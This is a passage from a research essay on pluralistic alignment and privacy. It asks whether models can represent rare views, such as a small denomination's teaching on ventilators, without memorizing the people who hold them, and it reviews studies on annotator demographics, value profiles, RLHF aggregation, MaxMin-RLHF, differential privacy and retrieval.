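Predictions improved with demographics and survey answers but worsened with IDs. But the dataset had no real IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues numbered each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. The full set of answers therefore identified people as precisely as the ID did, and the model with the lowest error was given enough information to single out nearly everyone.

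The difference must come from how the model used the information. It had learned from pretraining what "a parent who thinks religion is very important" means, but an ID number had no such prior meaning, and each annotator had rated only about 20 comments. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model used IDs poorly, and they cite strong evidence for this. On the same dataset, an earlier system called jury learning had an error of 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 with both demographics and IDs.

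But identification probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of survey answers and demographics. A model that received only race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also had an error of 0.79. Each combination of these three answers had 31 annotators on average, with a standard deviation of 142. Those figures imply that the average annotator shared a combination with several hundred others, so the model couldn't have been identifying individuals. It must have learned something that held across many annotators, although social media use is a habit and the opinion on toxic posts is an attitude. The size of the gain is less certain. A model that received only gender had an error of 1.0, worse than with no information about the annotator, which suggests that the results depended a good deal on chance variation in training.

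More recent work makes a stronger case for demographics. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that earlier studies failed because they looked at one attribute at a time. One such study, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), gave a network separate layers for each demographic group and found them no better than layers for randomly shuffled groups. (The ecological fallacy is assuming that a pattern in group averages holds for each member.) Zhang and Çöltekin used about eight attributes together, including political ideology and education. During training, their method moves the representations of two annotators' profiles closer together when the annotators give a text the same label, and further apart when they disagree.

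Their model reached an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxic comments, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. But combining more attributes also makes it easier to identify individual annotators. The researchers split the data by text, and their counts imply that at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test set were also in the training data. For toxic comments, about two-thirds were. The model with separate outputs had few ratings from each person to learn from, so its lower score doesn't show that individual patterns matter less than group ones.

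How much demographics improve on text alone also depends on the text encoder, which turns words into numbers. With the encoder used for the main results, adding demographics raised F1 on hate speech from 0.415 to 0.725. With two other encoders, the text-only model already scored about 0.70, and demographics added only about 0.01 on hate speech and about 0.03 on toxic comments.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, also report good results from a model that sends each input to different subnetworks depending on the annotator's demographics. But the model also receives a learned representation of each annotator, and in four of the five datasets at least 85% of the annotators overlap between training and test. The results therefore don't show how much the demographic information contributes.

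### Group patterns that carry over to new people

Some group patterns carry over, but they are small. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) tested several models on two datasets, MHS and POPQUORN. The test comments were new in both datasets, but the test annotators were new only in MHS. The table shows how much demographic information changed AUC, in percentage points.

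| Model | New annotators (MHS) | Known annotators (POPQUORN) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.60 | +7.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.49 | +2.43 |
| BERTweet | +0.15 | +2.39 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| BERTweet, with demographics used mainly when the text is unclear | +0.32 | +4.16 |

We would expect this if demographics mostly identify individuals. But the comparison is imperfect because POPQUORN includes many comments chosen for the disagreement they cause, and it has only 1,050 training comments, which leaves text-only models more room for improvement. Cai and Zafarani attribute the difference to these properties of the dataset.

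They also made 1,400 random splits of MHS, always testing on annotators who were not in the training data. Demographics helped slightly more when the test annotators' combinations of attributes had appeared in training. The correlation was 0.16 when annotators could rate a comment as hateful, unclear or not hateful, and 0.08 without the unclear ratings. Identifying individual annotators can't explain this pattern, so it is evidence, though weak, of learning about one person from others.

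In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

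Those figures show that, for ratings of offensiveness, race and age groups are not subpopulations in the sense Feldman's argument needs, where memorizing one member is worthwhile because the others have the same label. Memorizing one person's rating hardly helps predict the rating of another member of the same group more than memorizing a stranger's would. If rare perspectives exist in these data, demographic categories are a poor way to find them.

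Wang and colleagues argue that testing models on individuals hides what the models have learned about groups. Suppose 30% of all annotators find a comment offensive, but 40% of a particular group do. The best guess for any one member is still "not offensive", so knowing the group doesn't improve individual predictions, but it does improve an estimate of the group's average because individual differences cancel out across many people.

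The results fit this account. Including demographics didn't improve trained models' balanced accuracy on individuals, which was 58.3% without them and between 56.5% and 58.0% with them (guessing gives 50%). But it reduced the average squared error for groups from 0.198 to about 0.18, and for the whole pool of annotators from 0.120 to as little as 0.075.

Part of that improvement has little to do with knowing how particular groups judge. When asked what share of people would find a text offensive, models without demographics answered less than 10% for 37% of the texts, but the true share was that low for only 17%. Models that received an annotator's profile answered less than 10% for about 26%. Mentioning a profile seems to have made the models less likely to predict that nearly everyone agrees. Wang and colleagues also warn that the models' explanations sometimes relied on stereotypes, such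 as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

A further test left some groups out of training entirely, including Brazilians and people over 50. Individual predictions were about as good for the missing groups as for the others, but estimates of the groups' averages were worse, with a squared error of 0.310 instead of 0.255. Since demographics improve individual predictions so little anyway, the group figures are more informative. They suggest that a model needs some data from a group to estimate how its members judge.

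Averaging is also least useful for the rarest views. With Ruth alone, the average is just Ruth.

### Attitudes, values and past answers

Demographics might carry over poorly because they are only loosely related to what people think. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared demographics with more direct information. They trained a model on half of the raters in each of several datasets and tested it on the other half. For each new rater, the model received either the person's demographics, some of the person's earlier ratings, or a value profile, which is a short description of the person's values that another language model wrote after reading those ratings.

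Earlier ratings improved predictions most. On the four largest datasets, value profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey where about 10,000 Americans answered 77 opinion questions. There, demographics predicted new people's answers better than value profiles did, mainly because the demographics included political affiliation.

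This exception may matter more for rare perspectives than all the results on offensive comments, because Ruth's survey is also an opinion survey. Political affiliation is closely related to political opinions, much as her denomination is to her answer on ventilators. The four attributes in *Beyond Demographics* have no such connection to whether someone finds an email polite. A model can apparently learn a group's perspective and apply it to new members when the group label reflects the views being predicted. But the parties and ideologies that dominate American surveys have thousands of supporters in the data, so this doesn't show that a model can learn a small denomination's view from a few members.

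Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into a few clusters, each with one shared value profile. In the opinion survey and in a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, eight clusters predicted new raters about as well as individual profiles did. Recording which of eight clusters a person belongs to takes only three bits. Much of what looks personal in those datasets may therefore be shared by a common type of rater, and a model could learn it from many people without retaining much about any of them.

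In the opinion survey, the clusters largely matched political ideology. In the safety ratings, they cut across demographic groups, so asking raters for their age or race wouldn't reveal them. The two-cluster version mainly separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who react strongly to it.

Eight clusters are unlikely to include a rare view, because the algorithm picks the profiles that give the lowest total error, and ten people in 50,000 hardly affect the total. Ruth would be assigned to the closest common type. Clustering also worked less well on the two other large datasets, which covered hate speech and moral judgments. On those, it kept as little as a fifth of the useful information.

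An individual value profile avoids this problem because it can describe an unusual combination of values without training on the person who holds them. But a new person must first supply some ratings, at least two in this experiment. The personal information moves from the model's parameters to its input, where it is easier to inspect and delete. That information is still sensitive, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that people may not want a system to infer their values at all.

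*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found a similar order when predicting Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographic statements were more useful than any other kind of personal disclosure, but five of the user's comments that resembled the case being judged were more useful than those statements. Those five comments also worked better than all of the user's posts, so a system may need only a little information about a person if it is relevant.

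### From ratings to values

Every annotator in *Beyond Demographics* lived in the United States, and the four attributes did not include religion, politics or occupation. But one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used covers 21 countries, and demographics explained little of the individual variation there too. The results probably don't depend much on the choice of model. Orlikowski and colleagues found the same pattern for known annotators with a second model, Mistral 7B, on two of the tasks, and Wang and colleagues found little benefit for individual predictions across nine models, some of them much larger and newer.

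The tasks are a bigger limitation. People judge whether a tweet sounds intimate from a quick impression, which may vary with their mood, while their beliefs about withdrawing treatment may follow from a doctrine that members of their group learn and discuss. People who share a doctrine probably agree about treatment far more than people of the same age agree about tweets, so a model might be able to learn the group's view from a few members.

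None of these studies tests that for a small group. The datasets contain too few people from most minorities for researchers to learn much about them. Zhang and Çöltekin had only 64 test ratings from non-binary annotators on hate speech and 86 on toxic comments, and they caution against drawing conclusions from their model's good scores for that group. Researchers also assigned the texts to annotators, mostly at random, so any annotators who shared a rare view may never have rated a text that would reveal it.

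## What does pluralistic alignment need from minority data?

How much a model must learn about the people who hold a view depends on what the developer wants it to do with that view. A model needs little more than a written statement of the view to mention it, but it needs data from the people who hold the view to answer as they would. Even with unlimited data and no privacy protection, the usual way of aligning chatbots can lose a minority's view, so a model could memorize everyone who holds the view and still fail to represent them.

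### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective it is asked to adopt. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

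For Overton pluralism, a model needs to know the view and perhaps the reasons for it, and the clergy's pamphlet could supply both. Getting the view into the answer is harder. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and they suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. A view held by ten of 50,000 respondents would fall below almost any such minimum, so a developer would have to include it on other grounds. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to give answers of this kind, while an earlier system merged the outputs of several community-specific models. Both approaches require someone to decide which views belong in the answer.

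Steerable pluralism can require much more. The pamphlet is enough if a user asks for the official teaching of Ruth's denomination, but not if the user asks how members would judge a particular case. A model with data from Ruth alone could only answer the second question by imitating her. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering by broad attributes can reduce a group to a stereotype, which is likely if the model has no data from members.

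Distributional pluralism needs the least information about individuals. A table of how many people gave each answer is enough, and it doesn't have to link one person's answers together. But the model should express each view only in proportion to how many respondents hold it. If 1,000 of the 50,000 respondents share Ruth's view, the model should express it 2% of the time, and if ten do, once in 5,000 answers.

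Researchers have tested these aims unevenly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, found 29 papers that specified both an aim and a group of real people to measure success against. Four tested Overton pluralism, all against a whole population rather than a country or subgroup.

### What a good distributional score can hide

Suppose 50 of a survey's 50,000 respondents, or 0.1%, hold a view that a model never expresses. A common way to compare the model's answers with the survey is total variation distance, the largest gap between the two in the probability of any set of answers. If the model is otherwise accurate, the distance equals the missing view's share, which is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is smaller than the sampling error on the majority's answers, which typically moves each share by about 0.002 on an evenly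 split yes/no question.

Other measures do little better. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Sorensen and colleagues also list, would be about 0.0005 bits. Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the model gives the view a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely do. If the model gave the view a millionth of its true share, the divergence would be about the same as for predicting that 58% of people agree with something when 50% do.

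Errors about different groups can also cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates is wrong about each by 60 percentage points, yet it matches the overall figure of 50%.

The obvious remedy is to score each group separately, but this requires enough members for a reliable estimate. If nine of ten sampled holders of a view give the same answer, the 90% estimate would typically be off by about 9 percentage points by chance alone. A developer who teaches a model the view from the pamphlet therefore still needs holders' answers to check the result, but those answers can stay out of the training data.

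### How preference training loses minority views

Developers usually align chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show annotators two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to give higher scores to the replies that people choose, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The reward model's input normally doesn't include who made each choice.

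Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what such a reward model learns when people disagree. It ranks replies by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible replies, and p(a,b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, with a tie counting as one half. A reply's Borda count is therefore the average share of people who prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, so the result does not depend on a shortage of minority data.

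Suppose a chatbot can draft three kinds of hospital consent form. The standard form has one box that covers both stopping a treatment and not starting it. The flexible form has a separate box for each, as Ruth's denomination would want. The third leaves every decision to an ethics committee. In the table, 98% of annotators belong to the majority and 2% hold Ruth's view. Each form's value to a person ranges from 0 to 1.

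| Form | Value to the majority | Value to holders | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.980 |
| Flexible | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.990 |
| Committee | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.010 |

The flexible form has the highest average value because it is only slightly worse for the majority and matters a great deal to the holders. But the standard form easily wins the Borda count, because a comparison records which form a person prefers and not by how much. The majority's slight preference for a shorter form therefore counts as much per person as the holders' strong objection to it. With these values, the flexible form has the higher average once about 1% of annotators are holders, but it wins the Borda count only if more than a third are.

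Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. A developer could also ask people to rate how much each form matters to them. In this example, that would help 1,000 holders but not ten, because with ten holders in 50,000, the flexible form would win on average value only if each holder cared roughly 5,000 times as much as each member of the majority.

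The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If 40% of annotators were holders, the flexible form would win, but the majority could make the standard form win instead by pretending to prefer the committee form to the flexible one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on data in which half the choices were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. The text explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on either half alone, but only 53% when they combined the halves, so the method detected the conflict. But an even split is the easiest case. If only ten people in 50,000 held one of the views, the same difference of opinion would add about 1/1,250 as much variation. The researchers also had the reward model judge each reply by the bottom 1%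 of its predicted scores. In principle, that would protect a group that makes up 2% of annotators, but not one that makes up 0.02%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also proved that a single reward model can't fit groups with different preferences. The distance between the reward model's parameters and those that would suit a particular group is at least

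$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

where η is the group's share of the feedback, Δ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent each reply. The factor 1−η is 0.98 for a group with a 2% share and 0.9998 for one with a 0.02% share. Once a group is small, making it smaller hardly changes this limit, while making its preferences more distinctive does.

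They then trained single reward models on choices GPT-4 made while simulating two groups of users with different tastes. The table shows how often the models agreed with each group's choices as one group became rarer.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

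Guessing would be right half the time, so at 2:1, accuracy for the minority was already no better than chance. If the test data had had the same 10:1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would have been about 69%, almost the same as with equal groups, and would not have revealed the failure.

The alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains the reward models, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group currently has the lowest. On one pair of groups, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging by one group's tastes and 60.0% of the time when judging by the other's. For a model trained with a single reward on the 10:1 data, these rates were 55.1% and 45.1%.

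In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested separate reward models on 971 choices by 60 simulated raters. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9% with three, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The group they describe as the majority had 20 raters, the same as the other two, and ended up the worst served. The experiment therefore shows that averaging conflicting tastes is harmful, but it doesn't show that being rare is.

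Separate reward models create a different problem for very rare views. A reward model for ten people is trained only on those ten people's data, and in the version of the survey where only Ruth holds her view, the reward model for that view is a model of Ruth. If her group is the worst off, the chatbot is then trained to score well on that model. MaxMin-RLHF therefore avoids averaging away a minority's views by making the chatbot depend much more closely on the minority's members. The algorithm also has to find the group first, and if it sorts people into only a few groups, it would miss Ruth's for the same reason that clustering by value profiles would.

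### When other people's data can help

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the worst-off group is small, because the group's reward model has too few choices to learn from. When they replicated one experiment, the method brought the minority close to parity with the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

Their method learns a set of traits from everyone's choices and describes each group as a blend of them:

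$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

Here θ_u is the set of parameters for group u's reward model, the columns of B are the shared traits, and w_u contains the group's weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. If a reward model has 1,000 parameters and there are ten traits, the group's own data has to determine ten weights instead of all 1,000 parameters.

They tested this on two tasks with simulated groups. In the first, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In the second, both groups wanted correct solutions to maths problems, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step ones. The table shows how well each method satisfied the minority, on a scale from 0 to 1.

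| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

MaxMin training scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths when given the groups' true preferences. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. On maths, sharing traits did worse than using separate reward models once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and the shared traits only restricted what the model could learn. But the maths results are erratic, because MaxMin did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one.

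The researchers also built a shared trait into both tasks, which favours their method. When groups have no traits in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

Whether sharing would reduce a model's reliance on Ruth depends on what is unusual about her view. She may combine respect for religious teaching with a dislike of prolonged treatment, each of which thousands of other respondents have. The model would then learn the traits from their data and need only a few of her answers to estimate how strongly she has each one.

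But suppose everyone else treats stopping a ventilator and not starting one as equivalent. Every trait learned from them will give the two acts the same score, so no weighting of those traits can represent the distinction that Ruth's denomination makes. The model needs a new trait, which it can learn only from the people who make the distinction, and ten people in 50,000 barely affect the overall fit that determines the traits. If 1,000 members of a related denomination make the same distinction, the model will already have the trait and won't need to learn it from those ten.

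A developer could check for this by fitting the weights to some of a holder's answers and predicting the rest. If the model kept getting the same questions wrong for several holders, the shared traits probably couldn't represent their view. With only Ruth to test, the developer couldn't tell a missing trait from a personal exception like the one she makes for feeding tubes.

### Preferences that the choices never reveal

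All of these methods assume that people's choices reveal their preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) showed that choices often can't do this because the candidate replies are too similar. In one of its examples, a person asks a chatbot for help with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, their choices can't show which kind they wanted.

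One study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the replies of 21 language models. It compared them on two broad dimensions of values, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression. People's preferences varied widely in every country. In English, all 21 models almost always gave secular, self-expressive replies, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four candidate replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply.

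Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models towards each kind of value, using an AI judge to choose between replies. The fine-tuned models barely moved from their default behaviour when the replies were generated independently, but when the replies were deliberately varied, the judge preferred the fine-tuned models' replies to the original models' about 70% to 90% of the time.

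The Community Alignment dataset, which was collected with this technique, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and 44% of the comparisons come with an explanation in the annotator's own words. This detail should help researchers model unusual combinations of values, but it also lets a model learn much more about each person.

If every consent form that annotators see uses a single box for both stopping treatment and not starting it, no one can infer Ruth's view from her choices, or from those of 1,000 people who share it. A model could memorize all of those choices without learning the view. The remedy works only if whoever writes the replies already knows of the view. Zhang and colleagues found that models knew about traditional values but didn't express them by default. A model may not know what a small denomination teaches about ventilators,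 though, and four replies can't cover thousands of rare views. Letting annotators write their own preferred reply would avoid both problems, but it would mean collecting more of their own words.

### Whom to ask

Human feedback is expensive, so developers often have a model predict people's choices and ask real people about only some of them. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose whom to ask. Their method favours comparisons where the predictions seem likely to be wrong, people whose preferences the data currently represents badly, and any group the developer wants to prioritize. In tests on user profiles with synthetic preferences, the method used actual labels for 20% of comparisons and recovered 75% to 86% of the average benefit of having them for all comparisons.

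When the researchers gave one group priority by doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles, more than a third of the questions went to that group. The quality of its labels improved by 9 to 10 percentage points, but quality fell on average and for the people whom the data represented worst.

This approach would reduce the total amount of human data but collect the most from people whom models predict badly. People with rare views may often be in this group, so they would supply more information about themselves than others would.

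It could also overlook them entirely, because it estimates its likely errors by comparing a model's predictions with those of other models. Suppose all the models give Ruth a 2% chance of preferring the flexible form. The estimated squared error is then about 0.02, while a comparison to which the models give even odds has an estimated error of 0.25, so the algorithm would query that one first. If Ruth does prefer the flexible form, the actual squared error is 0.96. The method is therefore least likely to discover a view that every model is confidently wrong about.

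### Preference learning with differential privacy

Researchers have begun to combine preference learning with differential privacy, and they disagree about what to protect. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the annotator's choice between two replies and treat the prompt and replies as public. Their method builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. Reversing a choice changes the training gradient along only one direction, which depends only on the text, so they add randomness along that direction alone. DP-SGD, by comparison, adds it to every parameter. They report good results for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

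In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) protect the whole record because a user's prompt may describe an illness. They apply differential privacy only to the reward model, which then picks the best of several replies generated by the original model. This step causes no further privacy loss because it doesn't use the private data again. But if the original model never generates a consent form with two boxes, the reward model can't select one, however well it has learned Ruth's preference.

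Both guarantees cover one record at a time, so they protect an annotator's pattern of judgment much less than the user-level method for ratings described earlier does.

Neither paper appears to report separate results for annotators with minority preferences. Cho and Sun prove that privacy adds a term to the ordinary error, but their result concerns average performance under a single reward function. With a single reward model, privacy may do little further harm to people with rare views, because averaging has already removed their preferences.

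Protecting privacy would require more data once a developer gave the people who hold a minority view their own reward model. Suppose the developer protects each choice by randomized response with an epsilon of 1, which reverses about 27% of choices, and then corrects the totals for the reversals. To estimate the share of the group who prefer one reply, the developer would need about five times as many choices as without privacy if the group is evenly divided, and about eleven times as many if nine in ten of them agree.

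## Can a rare view be supplied without training on its holders?

A model can represent a rare view without training on its holders if somebody includes the view in the prompt. The theorems limit how accurate a system can be without the information in rare examples, but that information doesn't have to be in the model's parameters. A hospital administrator could paste two sentences from the clergy's pamphlet into a request for a consent form. The model could then add a second box, even if nobody from Ruth's denomination was in its training data.

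Moving Ruth's answers from the training set to a database doesn't avoid Feldman's theorem. Her label memorization is the same whether the system stores her answers in its parameters or looks them up in a file. The move does change who can see her answers and how easily she can correct or delete them. The system stops depending on her data only if the view comes from another source.

### Answers and profiles in the prompt

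The simplest method is to put some of a person's or group's earlier answers in the prompt and ask the model to predict the next one. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, found that with the models of the time, this worked worse than giving no examples. Their own method adds a small separate network and trains it on several groups. For each group, the network is given the members' answers to some survey questions and learns to predict their answers to the rest. It can then make predictions for a new group without further training.

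Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, using 15 or 20 examples from each new group. Its predictions were on average 7.1% closer to the US groups' answers than those of the next best method, and 8.4% closer for countries. The US groups overlap, because every respondent has an income, a race and a political ideology, so the people in a "new" group had already contributed to the figures for other groups. Countries and individuals don't overlap in this way. The method also did best on individuals, when the researchers gave it 12 of a person's 30 answers and had it predict the other 18.

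When a view has only one holder, the group version becomes the individual version, because every share is either 0% or 100%. The network also fills gaps with patterns from other groups. If people who distrust hospitals also oppose organ donation in every training group, the network will probably predict the same for Ruth's denomination, whether or not that is true.

Sorensen and colleagues' written value profiles can replace the examples. In a test of whether the wording drives the predictions, a language model saw two profiles and two sets of predicted answers and had to match them. It matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

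Ruth could therefore read her profile and correct it. She might need to, because several sets of values can explain the same answers, and the model that writes the profile may infer the wrong one. It could conclude from her answer on ventilators that she wants doctors to prolong life in all circumstances, which isn't what her denomination teaches.

### When a profile loses to the majority

Models given a profile of a person often fail to predict that person's unusual views. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B about 130 of each person's answers to the World Values Survey and had it predict others, nearly all of them choices between two statements. When a person's answer differed from the most common one, the model predicted it correctly only 16.3% of the time. On a second survey, where the prompt contained 18 answers about the person's general beliefs, the figure was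 18.1%.

These figures look worse than they are, because a model that always picked the most common answer would score zero on these cases by definition. Without a profile, the tested model scored about 3% on the second survey. The profile helped, but the model still gave the majority's answer more than four times out of five.

VISTA itself converts a person's answers into 32 numbers, which a second network uses to slightly adjust the language model's internal activity. It was right in 40.7% of these cases on the first survey and 24.4% on the second. It can also choose which questions to ask. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about eight of 131 questions and kept 94% of the benefit of asking them all. People therefore have to reveal much less, but the 32 numbers are harder to check than a written profile. And because VISTA learns from other respondents which questions are informative,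 it might never ask about the one subject on which Ruth is unusual.

Neither survey tests views as rare as hers. Answers counted as minority views made up 27% of the first set and 38% of the second.

All these methods try to infer answers a person hasn't given, which is harder than passing on a view somebody has already stated. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured the gap. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then separated lasting differences from noise using a survey that had asked the same people the same questions twice. Most of the lasting differences were specific to particular questions. A language model with a detailed record of the person captured about 10% of these, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

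The model captured about a quarter of the lasting, question-specific differences on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on 29 questions from outside that task. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. Either way, a user who wants the model to respect Ruth's view on ventilators would do better to state that view than to supply her age, denomination and life story.

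### What the prompt exposes

A prompt can reveal much more about Ruth than a trained model would retain. The company that runs the model may keep a log of every prompt. A stored value profile is a plain-language guess about her beliefs that anyone with access to the file can read. Differential privacy during training does not protect the prompt, the log or the profile.

The exposure also depends on whose conversations use the information. If the profile is used only in Ruth's own chats, the main risks are the company and anyone who breaks into its systems. But if the developer puts her comment into the hidden instructions the model receives in every conversation, so that it considers her view for everybody, any user who gets the model to repeat those instructions can read about her father's last week. That is probably much easier than extracting one comment from a model trained on 50,000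 comments.

### Texts that a community has published

In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions prototypes and products that already use a community's knowledge bank to tailor a chatbot's replies.

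With retrieval, a view's rarity is no longer a disadvantage. A model may need to see a fact many times in training to learn it, but a search engine can find a pamphlet that exists in one copy. If the clergy revise their teaching, they can replace the file, and the next reply will use the new version. They can also withdraw the file, although this won't remove its text from models that have already trained on it.

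However, retrieval only helps if the search finds the passage. A nurse who asks what the denomination teaches about ventilators will get the pamphlet, but an administrator who asks for a standard consent form without mentioning religion probably won't. Retrieval can therefore help a model state a rare view when asked about it, but the view may still have no effect on the model's ordinary work. A developer could reduce this problem by having the system search for groups that object to the usual form before it answers.

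Finding the right text doesn't guarantee a faithful reply either. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model may respond to a description of a perspective without representing it correctly. The developer would therefore still need a few members to check the replies, and they could also point out where people depart from the pamphlet's doctrine.

The clergy chose to publish, so the privacy risk shifts mainly to the people who use the system. A search for one denomination's teaching on ventilators suggests that one of its members is on a ventilator, and a hospital's logs may show who made the search. The people described in the documents also still face some risk. A collection of members' testimonies could include Ruth's story about her father, and retrieval would reproduce it word for word. If her blog is the only public source for the view, retrieval can represent it only by quoting her.

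### Statements agreed by a group

A group can instead give the developer a written statement of its beliefs. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model to follow a "constitution" based on the rules with broad support, rather than training it on each participant's answers.

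An exercise open to the whole country would almost certainly miss Ruth's view. If her denomination has 20,000 members among 50 million people, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one member, who would lose every vote. To capture her view, the denomination would have to hold its own exercise.

If 1,000 members vote and publish only the result, the statement reveals very little about any of them. The protection is weaker for small groups. When ten people publish a unanimous statement, everyone who knows they took part knows how each voted. A statement that nine of the ten agree may expose the tenth to the rest of the parish. The list of participants becomes the sensitive record, so the organizers should keep it separate from the statement or destroy it.

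A group statement can also hide disagreement. If members split 60 to 40 on ventilators, a majority vote would produce a clear statement that misrepresents two members in five. Publishing the split would help if the group is large enough to keep the people who disagree from being identified. In a group of ten, the organizers have to either leave out a dissenter's view or expose the person who holds it.

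It also matters who writes the statement. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give the example of autism in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Caretakers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while autistic people have wanted accommodation and less stigma. If hospital chaplains wrote the statement for Ruth's denomination, they might similarly misrepresent its members' views.

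Published survey totals are another kind of group information that doesn't describe individuals. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, created many artificial characters by prompting a language model, then chose a weighted mixture whose combined answers matched a population's published totals. Across 14 US surveys, the mixture predicted the totals for other questions with an average squared error of 0.014, at a cost of about 80 cents per survey. But this score, like other measures of overall fit, would barely change if a rare view disappeared. The method also drops characters that contribute little to the fit, so it would probably drop one who thinks like Ruth.

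### Synthetic text with differential privacy

A developer could also train a language model on the survey comments with differential privacy, have it write new comments, and delete the originals. The same privacy guarantee then covers anything the developer does with the new comments, including training another model on them.

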